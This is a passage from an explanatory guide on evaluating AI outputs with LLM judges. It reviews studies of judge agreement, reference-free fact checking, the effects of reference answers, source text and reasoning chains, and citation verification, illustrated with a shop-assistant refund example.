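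The missing information matters because judges and people may resolve doubtful cases differently. If managers choose no when unsure and the judge chooses yes, they will appear to disagree even though they would accept the same answers. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking for every rating that could reasonably apply, called a *response set*. The shop can then decide whether to block any reply that a reasonable person could call rude, or only replies that every reasonable person would call rude.

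In an example about toxic online comments, the method of measuring agreement changed which judge ranked best. Under forced choice, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of eight judges and Mistral Small the second worst. Under response sets, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions about which comments to filter were 30% less consistent with human decisions. Across the 11 tasks and nine models in the final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, choosing a judge by forced-choice agreement gave results up to 31% worse than choosing by response sets.

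The datasets in these experiments contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers simulated the human response sets by assuming various rates at which people would also have accepted the other answer. The results therefore show how badly forced choice can mislead a team, but not how often it does. The researchers did measure the judges' response sets. When a judge called a summary not fluent, the estimated chance that it would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from 10% to 53% across judges.

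A team with an existing forced-choice dataset may not have to relabel all of it. In the simulations, collecting both forced-choice and response-set ratings for 100 items was enough to choose judges almost as well as collecting response-set ratings for every item.

### Verdicts that do not follow the rubric

An AI judge's overall verdict may not follow from the criteria in its rubric. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges evaluate responses to Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. Each judge scored the responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The researchers tested how well the five scores predicted each judge's own verdicts, allowing for interactions between the criteria. The scores failed to explain 26% of the variation in verdicts for GPT-4o-mini and up to 90%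 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Conciseness had almost no influence on the overall verdicts, although it was in the rubric.

These judges are old, and newer ones may be more predictable. Cao and colleagues correctly predicted about 82% of overall choices from attribute judgments. However, they used far more attributes and predicted only which response won, so the two results are not directly comparable.

Feuer and colleagues also found that scores on most pairs of criteria correlated above 0.93. This could be a *halo effect*, in which a general impression influences the score on every criterion. But good responses are often both more correct and more complete, so a high correlation does not prove that the judges confused the two.

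In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tried to separate these explanations using student essays. The method estimates each essay's quality and each judge's strictness, then checks whether the remaining errors on different criteria are correlated, which would suggest a halo effect. When judges and people scored the same essays on the same criteria, no judge had a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters. An initial comparison had suggested that the judges' halo effect was at least as strong as that of trained people, but it used different essays and criteria for the two groups. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

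The essay study also found that judges differed widely in strictness. Twelve judges scored Brazilian practice-exam essays from 0 to 1,000, and their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. But the harshest judge's average score was 219 points below the most lenient judge's. On English essays, two trained people's average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it.

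### Do narrower criteria solve this?

One remedy that often helps is to replace "Which reply is better?" with specific questions, as *SLR-Eval* did for software designs. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) found that adding criteria raised DeepSeek-V3's agreement with expert preferences from a kappa of 0.61 to 0.68 on summarization and from 0.49 to 0.79 on content generation.

Asking about each criterion separately can also reduce the halo effect. When Sunkavalli used a separate request for each criterion, the typical correlation between errors fell from 0.31 to 0.16 among six inexpensive judges. But this may not change which version wins. Feuer and colleagues found that separate scoring changed the scores considerably but not the models' ranking.

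Narrow criteria can still be hard to apply. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found substantial noise when leading models checked detailed criteria for research and coding tasks. People have trouble too. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), physicians decided whether medical answers met individual yes-or-no criteria. In 94.1% of cases only two physicians gave a verdict, so when they disagreed there was no majority for a judge to match. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), longer rubrics add a further risk because each new criterion can interfere with the others.

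A rubric that lists criteria without weighting them also leaves open which answer is better when the criteria conflict. Pan and colleagues give the example of two answers to "How can I get to campus?" One names two travel options and mentions the cost, while the other recommends a single option in no more than 12 words. Each meets two of the four criteria. The longer answer wins if naming options and mentioning cost carry 70% of the weight, and the shorter one wins if they carry 30%.

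Judges often choose a winner anyway. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol 200 pairs with conflicts of this kind, showing each pair in both orders. Without a rule for trade-offs, it chose a winner 44% of the time, and in about two-thirds of those verdicts it did not state the priority it had relied on. When the prompt included the strict rule from the MultiPref test, it never chose a winner. Smaller models may not follow such a rule. Six open models, without step-by-step reasoning, chose winners in 9% to 81% of conflicts even though the prompt forbade it.

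A team can state its priorities in the judge's prompt or learn them from labelled examples. Cao and colleagues compared these approaches on four judges, using the six attributes that best predicted the labels in each dataset. Listing the attributes in the prompt raised agreement with the labels by 1.2 to 3.0 percentage points. Fitting weights to the judge's own attribute judgments raised it by 2.5 to 4.8 points. Fitted weights were clearly better for three of the judges and about equal for the fourth.

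Neither approach helps if the judge rates the responses differently from people on the individual criteria. Pan and colleagues tested this on 23 MultiPref pairs in which all four people had found the same conflict between criteria. Under the strict rule, neither response should have won, but GPT-6.1 Sol chose a winner in 16 of its 45 valid verdicts. Each time, it had correctly applied the rule to its own criterion ratings, which showed no conflict.

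## Can a judge check a fact without a reference answer?

For many factual questions, a judge without a reference answer must rely on its own ability to answer them. Suppose the shop's assistant in the earlier example promises a £34 refund to the customer who returns two of five discounted items. The judge can calculate the refund and compare it with £34, or it can decide whether £34 looks plausible. Experiments suggest that judges do some of both.

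### The judge as a hidden solver

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, treat a reference-free judge as a hidden solver. Their model covers questions with one right answer out of $k$ possible answers, and makes three assumptions:

1. The judge works out its own answer, which is right with probability $c$, whatever the system under test answered. This probability is the judge's competence.
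2. When the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to settle on any of the other $k-1$ answers.
3. The judge accepts the system's answer if it matches its own, and otherwise rejects it.

The judge therefore accepts a right answer with probability $c$. It accepts a wrong answer only if its own answer is wrong, which has probability $1-c$, and matches the one it is judging, which then has probability $1/(k-1)$. Its false pass rate is the product, $(1-c)/(k-1)$.

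These two rates determine the judge's AUC. If the judge accepts a share $T$ of right answers and a share $F$ of wrong ones, it scores a right answer above a wrong one with probability $T(1-F)$ and ties with probability $TF + (1-T)(1-F)$. Adding the first to half of the second gives $\frac{1}{2}(1 + T - F)$, which is also the judge's balanced accuracy. Here $T$ is $c$ and $F$ is $(1-c)/(k-1)$, so $T - F$ simplifies to $(ck-1)/(k-1)$, which gives:

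$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{ck-1}{2(k-1)}$$

With four possible answers, a judge that guesses has a competence of 0.25 and an AUC of 0.50, so its verdicts carry no information. A judge with a competence of 0.70 accepts 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, for an AUC of 0.80. AUC exceeds 0.5 only if $c$ is greater than $1/k$, the chance of guessing correctly. With free-text answers, $k$ is very large and two solvers rarely make exactly the same mistake, so the formula approaches $(1+c)/2$, which would give the second judge an AUC of 0.85.

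### When the judge makes the same mistake

The second assumption is optimistic, because models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes. If the shop's deadline were 14 days, an assistant that had not retrieved the policy might say 30 days because many shops allow 30. A judge without the policy might accept the reply for the same reason.

Chen and colleagues allow for this by replacing the second assumption with $\rho$, the rate at which the judge's own answer matches the system's when the system is wrong. The formula becomes $\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2}(1 + c - \rho)$. The table shows the effect of $\rho$ when there are four possible answers.

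| Judge's competence | Judge's mistakes | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Spread evenly | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 40% | Spread evenly | 40% | 20% | 0.60 |
| 40% | Two-thirds match the system's | 40% | 40% | 0.50 |
| 70% | Spread evenly | 70% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 70% | All match the system's | 70% | 30% | 0.70 |

A useful judge must beat the guessing rate, but that is not enough. A judge that gets 40% of the questions right is well above guessing, but it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones if two-thirds of its mistakes match the system's.

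*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) measured how often judges share mistakes on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical answers. When a specialised decision model gave a wrong verdict, three language-model judges repeated the mistake in 55.8% of their verdicts, compared with the 27.5% expected if errors were independent. This is only indirect evidence about the mistakes a judge shares with the system it grades, because the comparison was between judges.

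### Why easy questions flatter a judge

The formula also treats all questions as equally hard, but systems answer easy questions correctly more often. A judge can therefore use a question's difficulty to guess whether an answer is correct without checking it.

Suppose the shop's assistant answers an easy question and a hard question ten times each, getting the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. A judge ignores what the replies say and scores every reply to the easy question 90 and every reply to the hard one 40. Of the 100 pairs of a right and a wrong reply, the judge scores the right reply higher in 81, ties in 18 and scores the wrong reply higher in one. With ties counted as half, its AUC is 0.90. But if a new version of the assistant started getting the easy question wrong, the judge's scores would not change.

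Chen and colleagues remove this effect by comparing right and wrong answers only to the same question. Any bonus the judge gives to easy questions then raises both scores equally and cancels out. The imaginary judge's AUC falls to 0.50, as it should. The method needs several answers to each question, including at least one right and one wrong.

### Where judges could tell right from wrong

To test the model, Chen and colleagues used a program that repeatedly rewrites an AI agent's instructions and keeps the changes that improve its results. A judge, Claude Sonnet, scored the agent's answers, but its scores did not affect which changes the program kept. The researchers measured the judge's competence by having it answer the questions itself.

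| Questions | Chance of guessing right | Judge's competence | Highest AUC the formula allows | Observed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, five options | 20% | 27% | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Factual questions, free text | Near 0 | 57% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Graduate-level science, four options | 25% | 63% | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The judge's scores were usable on factual and science questions but no better than chance on mathematics. The mathematics and factual results compare answers to the same question. Comparing answers across different questions raised the AUC on factual questions by 0.12, to 0.86, because some questions were harder than others. The science result may be inflated in the same way, because the agent answered each science question only once and its answers could only be compared across questions.

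Four judges from other developers showed a similar pattern. None answered more than 21% of the mathematics questions correctly, and their AUCs ranged from 0.31 to 0.57 on those questions and from 0.67 to 0.80 on factual ones. DeepSeek-V4-flash was competent in science but not in mathematics. It answered 73% of the science questions correctly and had an AUC of 0.76, but it answered only 8% of the mathematics questions correctly, often because it reached its limit on reasoning length, and its AUC there was 0.31. Beating the guessing rate may not be enough to make a model a good judge, since MiMo-7B answered 42% of the science questions correctly but had an AUC of 0.47.

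Some results exceeded the formula's ceiling. Qwen-7B answered 33% of the factual questions correctly, which should limit its AUC to about 0.67, but it scored 0.77. That score includes the effect of easy questions, and a correction as large as Claude Sonnet's would lower it to 0.65. Claude Haiku also scored 0.79 on science against a ceiling of 0.69. Question difficulty could explain this too, or the formula's first assumption could be wrong, since reading a proposed answer may help a judge find the right one. The formula is more useful for ruling judges out than for predicting how well they will do.

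A team that uses it needs a realistic estimate of competence, and published benchmark scores can be far too high. Claude Sonnet correctly answered 84.0% of the graduate science questions it finished, but only 62.6% if unfinished questions count as wrong. It scored 54.7% on similar questions that were less likely to be in its training data. With four answer options, a score of 84.0% would allow an AUC of 0.89, and a score of 54.7% would allow 0.70.

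Chen and colleagues also ran a small trial in which the judge decided which changes to keep. On factual questions, a judge with an AUC of 0.74 accepted no harmful changes but rejected 44% of the useful ones. Another judge had an AUC of 0.62, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from chance. It accepted a third of the harmful changes, the same share as a gate that decided at random. Each result comes from only three runs.

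### Questions that the judge cannot answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested more directly how a judge's ability to answer a question relates to its ability to grade other answers. They wrote 160 business and finance questions with expert answers, corrected the faulty reference answers in MT-Bench, and collected human verdicts on 1,200 model responses. They also recorded whether each judge could answer each question itself.

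In the pairwise test, the judge compared a correct response with an incorrect one. It had either no reference, its own answer as the reference, or a reference written by a person. The table shows the judge's agreement with the human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | Did it answer the question correctly? | No reference | Its own answer | Human-written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
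| GPT-4o | No | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

The two stronger judges did worse on questions they could not answer themselves, and a human-written reference removed most of the gap. These are 2024 models. Newer judges can answer many more questions but should have the same problem on questions that are hard for them. An overall average can hide this weakness if the judge knows most of the answers.

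The table also shows that judges do not always work out their own answer before grading. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, its kappa rose from 0.51 to 0.78 when the prompt included its own answer, which would not have helped if it had already worked that answer out. Without that answer in the prompt, GPT-4o often failed to apply its ability to solve the question, much as the older GPT-4 did on the mathematics questions in the study by Zheng and colleagues. Having the judge answer first, which a later section covers, can therefore help, but only when the answer is right.

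A good reference can also make up for a weaker model. When judges graded one response at a time, Qwen 2.5 7B with human-written references reached a kappa of 0.63, compared with 0.48 for the much stronger GPT-4o without references. In the pairwise test, the advantage was smaller (0.56 against 0.47), and GPT-4o did better than Qwen when given its own answers as references (0.64).

The correctness of the reference matters most. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, its own answers worked about as well as human-written references once people had verified them. Deliberately wrong references reduced the judge's kappa to 0.21, below the 0.46 it achieved with no reference. A team can therefore save time by having a model draft the reference answers, as long as somebody checks them.

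Even with a reference, a judge's prior knowledge can affect its verdict. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with different answers and found that judges often failed to grade by the new references when these contradicted their prior knowledge. GPT-4o sometimes did the same in the study by Krumdick and colleagues. In one case, it identified that a reference had swapped the definitions of two financial products and accepted the correct response anyway. That is useful when the reference is wrong, but a shop with an unusual returns policy needs its judge to grade by that policy.

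In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), the judge's overall balanced accuracy on 500 pairs rose from 0.645 with no supporting material to 0.919 with a reference answer. Part of that gain is easy to achieve, because a correct answer often repeats the reference. For summaries, where many different answers are acceptable, a reference instead led the judge to reject correct sentences. Source text, covered in the next section, does not have to contain the answer in any particular form.

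### Which way the errors lean

If judges behaved exactly as the basic model assumes, they would be too strict. A hidden solver rejects a right answer whenever its own answer is wrong, but it accepts a wrong answer only if it made the same mistake. If all questions were equally hard, its false pass rate could therefore never exceed its false alarm rate.

Real judges often show the opposite pattern. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had Qwen3-8B answer 500 short factual questions, of which it got 23% right. Other models then judged the answers without a reference, first seeing only the answer and then also the reasoning that had led to it. Their published error figures are shares of all answers, which convert to these rates:

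| Judge | False passes, answer only | False passes, with reasoning | False alarms, answer only | False alarms, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 77% | 92% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

When they saw only the answer, all five judges accepted wrong answers much more often than they rejected right ones. Question difficulty could explain some of this, since the questions Qwen3-8B got wrong were probably hard for the judges too. But if Llama3-8B accepted wrong answers only when they matched its own, it would have had to produce the same wrong answer as a different model about three-quarters of the time. It seems more likely that it accepted plausible answers when it could not produce the right one.

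In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found that judges can give too much credit when they have no reference answer. Working in three languages, they first tested how much each judge knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference answer and where it appeared.

Judges can pass too many wrong answers even when they have a reference. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models as judges on mathematics, science and general reasoning, with the right answer in the prompt. For the three best judges, about 60% to 65% of errors were false passes, meaning that the judge accepted a wrong solution. The share of wrong solutions accepted depends on how many solutions were wrong. The best judge, Phi-4, misjudged about 10% of solutions. If one solution in five was wrong, it would have accepted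 roughly a third of the wrong solutions and rejected only about 5% of the right ones.

Some of these false passes may be labelling mistakes. A program extracted each solution's final answer and marked the solution wrong if it could not find one, so a judge that recognised a correct answer in an unusual format would have been charged with a false pass. The best judges also all scored close to 80% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, which is surprisingly low for models that had the answer in front of them.

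A judge can also be too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with those of people who had the official answers. The judge accepted only 3% of the wrong answers but rejected 15% of the right ones, often because they left out detail. The *SLR-Eval* panel made the same kind of error when it checked software reviews against specific criteria.

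### How a written solution sways the verdict

Many systems now produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers can show this reasoning to the judge. In tests by Tu and colleagues, doing so led weak judges to pass more wrong answers and strong judges to reject more answers, both right and wrong. Qwen3-8B's false pass rate rose from 50% to 86%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 29% to 8%, but it also began to reject 44% of the right answers. The judges had to give their verdicts without reasoning first, which may have increased the influence of the reasoning they were shown.

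When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning, every judge, including the strong ones, accepted more answers after reading the reasoning. Tu and colleagues suggest that the model's explanations looked convincing even when they were wrong.

An easy test set can make this effect look like an improvement. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 94% of the answers were right. Adding the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's agreement with the labels from 75% to 95%. But the number of wrong answers it accepted rose from 12 to 26 out of 30, and it was close to accepting every answer.

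Judges also reacted to irrelevant parts of the reasoning. Tu and colleagues inserted four true statements unrelated to the question, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, and left the answers unchanged. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18% when the statements came at the start, and to 39% when they came at the end.

A bad solution can mislead a judge's own reasoning too. Laddha and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on one mathematics test fell from 96% to 86% when it reasoned at length instead of giving a one-word verdict. Most of the extra errors were on solutions with plausible steps but a wrong final answer. Longer reasoning still helped with other tasks. For example, it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71% to 95% on questions about what a pronoun refers to.

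In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested whether judges check the steps of a solution or mainly its conclusion. They used simple text edits to introduce errors into 720 mathematics solutions with correct answers. Three judges, which could reason before giving a verdict, then assessed the original and edited versions. The table shows how many they accepted.

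| Edit | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed midway, final answer still right | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer changed everywhere it appeared | 25% | 54% | 62% |

A wrong number in the middle of a solution made no measurable difference. The two larger judges usually rejected a wrong final answer, but they accepted it more often when the rest of the solution agreed with it. A judge that had solved the problem itself would have treated both cases alike, because the final answer was equally wrong. Qwen3.6 seems to have relied partly on a mismatch between the steps and the final answer, which is absent when a system carries an early mistake through to the end.

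The researchers did not check by hand whether later steps depended on each edited number, so some of the changes midway may have been harmless. Even so, a team should be wary of treating a judge's approval as evidence that a system's intermediate steps are sound. In the refund example, the assistant might list the wrong price for one item and still state the right total. If customers see the list, the shop could use code to compare each price with the order.

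Judges can also fail to notice when a system reached a right answer by an invalid shortcut, such as guessing a formula instead of deriving it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had specialists examine 300 solutions to hard science and mathematics problems for such shortcuts. A panel of AI judges detected only 61% of the cases the specialists identified. The detection rate was highest in mathematics, at 76%, and lowest in chemistry, at 44%.

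### Checks that are easier than solving

The hidden-solver argument has an important limit, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. In one problem that Ren and colleagues discuss, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. Finding them takes some work, but a judge that can run calculations could multiply six proposed numbers and confirm that they are consecutive primes without knowing how to solve the problem.

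Chen and colleagues give other examples, including checking units, testing a boundary case and verifying one step of a proof. They restrict their model to tasks without such shortcuts, because it would underestimate the judge on tasks that have them. Many of these checks can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. If the assistant promises a refund larger than the customer's original payment, the judge can reject the reply without calculating the correct amount. A refund of £34 on a £100 order would pass that check but could still be wrong.

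A team can look for such checks in its own product and put them in the judge's instructions, or in code where possible. For refunds, it might check that the amount is not negative, does not exceed the payment, and is zero when the customer returns nothing. None of these checks would catch the reply that gives the deadline as 60 days, because the judge needs the returns policy to spot that error.

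## What must a judge be shown to check a claim?

A user asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it spotted the error, because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

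The reply is fluent and cautious, and nothing in it reveals the mistake. A stronger judge might have learned what building work costs, but it still could not detect that the price was in the passages.

### The same judge with and without the source

In the experiment behind this example, each judge checked the same outputs twice with the same instructions. The only difference was whether it saw the source material. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini.

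One test used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people have labelled by whether a given document supports them. Without the document, the judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587, not far above chance. With the document, it was between 0.775 and 0.795. Supplying the document therefore added about 0.2, compared with about 0.02 for switching from the worst judge to the best.

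Giving Gemini the document reduced its false alarm rate from 43% to 15%. Together with its balanced accuracy, these figures imply that its false pass rate fell from about 42% to 26%, so it still accepted about a quarter of the unsupported claims.

The home-extension reply comes from a second collection, RAGTruth, in which people marked the errors in answers that systems wrote from retrieved text. The judges had to quote the faulty passages. Their F1 score combines the share of marked errors they found with the share of their quotations that were errors, and a perfect score is 1. Without the source, the best of the three judges was Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 0.217, while Gemini scored 0.336 with the source.

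A judge that can't see the source may flag correct text as well as miss errors. Without the source, the judges flagged 73% to 80% of the text in error-free answers, perhaps partly because the instructions listed errors to look for. Adding a check for internal contradictions made Gemini flag less text, but the share of marked errors it found fell from 65% to 30%. Such a check can miss errors because an answer can be consistent and still contradict its source.

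Showing the judge the source did not always help. On summaries of long documents, it raised Gemini's balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, apparently because the judge could not use so much text well. On translations from English into German and Russian, seeing the original made the judge miss more errors.

The researchers also wrote down numerical predictions before running their experiments. Of the 81 they tested, 50 went in the expected direction, but only 32 met their bar. The broad contrast between informed and uninformed judges still held up well. A team should therefore expect the source to help its own judge, but should not assume that it will help by 0.2.

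### How much of the source, and in what form?

A judge may need only a small part of the source, if it is the right part. For 166 RAGTruth answers, the researchers selected the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the text. Gemini found 90.8% of the marked errors with only these sentences and 92.7% with the full source. It made slightly more false complaints with the selected sentences, 3.73 per error-free answer instead of 3.36.

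Short excerpts save money but can leave out an exception. If the shop's policy allows 30 days for most returns and 14 days for sale items, a search based on the claim "you have 30 days" could easily return only the general rule. When the whole policy fits on a page, supplying all of it is safer.

Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, with almost no loss of recall. However, asking the judge to restate the source before grading lowered balanced accuracy on summaries of long documents from 0.700 to 0.665, even though most of the restatements were faithful.

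Giving a judge the wrong document is worse than giving it extra ones. Gemini made 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer when given the source for a different question, compared with 12.4 when given no source and 7.5 when given the right one. Mixing the right source with ten irrelevant documents reduced recall by only five percentage points.

Even the user's question can lead a judge that has no source to reject correct answers. On one set of factual questions, Gemini rejected 20% of correct answers when it was given only the answer, and 54% when it was also given the question. The question may have prompted Gemini to generate its own answer and reject anything different, although the two prompts also differed in wording.

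The checker does not have to be a large language model. The researchers built one from a small model that only decides whether one text follows from another, and used it to compare each claim with the source sentences. On RAGTruth, it found about as many errors as Gemini and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, however, it rejected 92% of the correct ones because it treated paraphrases as unsupported.

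### Feedback from a judge that cannot see the requirements

Some teams send the problems a judge flags back to the system so it can revise its answer. False alarms do more damage there than at a gate, because the system may change something that was already right.

The researchers measured this with IFEval, a set of instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit or a keyword. Two small models revised their own responses once, and the program counted how many requirements the responses met.

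| Feedback before the revision | Requirements met afterwards |
|---|---|
| Complaints from a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| No complaints, only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| Complaints from a judge that also saw the instructions | 88% |
| An exact list of the failed requirements | 90% |

The responses met 84% of the requirements before revision. The uninformed judge's complaints led the models to fix 90 failures and break 331 requirements they had already met. When the models were only told to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. In a smaller test with three rounds of uninformed feedback, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then to 71% and 68%.

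Few real judges would see a response without the request that led to it. The researchers ran another version in which the judge saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements, as if a developer had put those in a separate system prompt. One round of feedback still lowered the share of requirements met by eight percentage points. The same could easily happen to the shop if its JSON rule were in the assistant's instructions but not in the judge's.

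A judge that has seen the requirements can still give unhelpful feedback. On school arithmetic, complaints from Gemini slightly lowered the share of correct solutions, even when Gemini had seen the problem, while complaints from Claude Haiku 4.5 raised it by 5.7 percentage points.

### When a reference answer helps and when it hurts

Many teams already have reference answers and may want to use them instead of the source. On the question-answering pairs from the previous section, where each question has one right answer, the reference worked even better than the supporting text (balanced accuracy of 0.919 against 0.852).

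The result was the reverse on news summaries. The judge had to find the factual errors in 632 sentences, and the reference was a good human-written summary of the same article.

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Errors found | Correct sentences rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
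| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

A reference summary shows only one acceptable selection of details from the article, so the judge rejects a new summary's true details if the reference leaves them out. Most of these wrong rejections remained even when the judge also had the article. The judge may have relied on the reference, perhaps because comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one. Two repeat runs gave nearly the same results, but all the runs used the same judge and the same collection of summaries.

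The shop could face the same problem. A reference reply works well for "How many days do I have to return this?", but a new reply to "How do I return this?" might mention that customers can print the label in a shop. That could be true and useful but missing from the reference.

Short references cause similar trouble. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* compared answers about Korean fire-safety law with official replies from the fire agency, and it rejected 15% of the right answers. These false alarms made up only 10.8% of all cases because 28% of the answers were wrong. If a better product gave right answers 95% of the time, the same judge would raise false alarms on about 14% of all answers.

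Most of these false alarms occurred when the official reply was brief and the answer being tested was more specific. The human raters also had the relevant legal documents, so they could check the extra detail. The judge's prompt contained only the question, the official reply and the answer, so the judge could not tell whether that detail was correct or invented.

References can also be incomplete or out of date. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had people fact-check answers to general-knowledge questions after the answers had been labelled correct or wrong using references. They estimate that about 30% of the answers labelled wrong were factually correct, while only about 4% of those labelled correct were wrong.

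Their alternative grader accepts an answer that matches the reference, unless it also contains a serious factual error. Otherwise it checks the answer against a short note of facts from Wikipedia. It searches for these facts using only the question, so that a wrong answer can't steer the search towards text that seems to support it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the grader took an average of 0.08 off correct answers, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for judges that saw only the references. It gave wrong answers an average of 0.07, compared with 0.03 from the strictest of those judges.

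The extra facts helped mainly where the references were inadequate. On answers originally labeled as matching the references, a simple yes-or-no judge was more accurate. The new grader's advantage also depended on the model it used. With GPT-6.1 Terra instead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, its average error was no lower than that of the ordinary judges.

### Why the right evidence is not enough

Judges can disagree widely even when they all have the same evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave ten models identical passages for each of 293 claims and asked whether the passages supported the claim, refuted it or did not settle it. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 85% on FEVER, whose claims come from Wikipedia, and from 48% to 72% on AVeriTeC, which contains real-world claims that fact-checkers have investigated.

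Two-thirds of the claims in AVeriTeC are false, so a judge that rejected every claim would score 66%. Only two of the ten models beat that. Model size was a poor guide to accuracy. The best model on AVeriTeC, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, scored six percentage points higher than the 122-billion-parameter version.

The researchers did not check whether the passages in this comparison always contained enough evidence, so some of the errors may be due to missing evidence rather than the judges. They did check this in a separate test of the 9-billion-parameter model, which made 62 errors on claims for which annotators had identified evidence. In 56 of those cases, the model's prompt contained all of that evidence.

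Some of these errors had little to do with understanding the evidence. One claim stated that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to their country's prosperity. The judge read a passage that contradicted this and reasoned correctly that the claim was false, but wrote "supported" in the verdict field. A program detected the inconsistency and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong. Eight of the ten models compared gave at least one verdict that contradicted their own assessment of the passages.

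Other errors arose because the judge required more explicit proof than the annotators did. For example, it did not accept a passage describing *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction as proof that the film was not horror. This was reasonable, since a film can be both. A team can avoid some of these disputes by telling the judge which inferences to accept. If the policy allows returns within 30 days of delivery, the judge should accept "You can no longer return an item that arrived seven weeks ago", even though the policy does not state this directly.

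Judges can also make the opposite mistake and treat related text as proof. When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced a small store of selected passages with all of Wikipedia, accuracy on FEVER fell from 81% to 62%. Most of the loss came from 34 claims that the annotators considered impossible to settle. The judge recognised 24 of them as impossible to settle when it searched the small store, but only 6 when it searched Wikipedia. The small store often held nothing about the subject, whereas Wikipedia usually had a relevant page, and the judge then reached a firm verdict. Some of those verdicts may have been right, because the annotators could have missed evidence elsewhere on Wikipedia. Still, a team should test what its judge does when the policy covers a topic but not the customer's question.

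### Checking citations

When an answer cites its sources, a judge can check each claim against the page cited for it. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on 624 pairs of a claim and its cited page. The judges decided whether each page was relevant and whether it supported the claim.

The researchers had deliberately introduced errors into many of the claims. One claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one. The judges rejected about 86% of the claims with the subtlest changes and nearly all claims that stated the opposite of the truth.

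The judges' main weakness was rejecting good citations. Their false alarm rate for factual support ranged from 18% to 47%. If a gate requires every citation to pass, even a judge with an 18% false alarm rate would let through only about 37% of answers with five sound citations, assuming its errors are independent. It would be better to have a person review rejected citations, or to allow a certain share of citations to fail.

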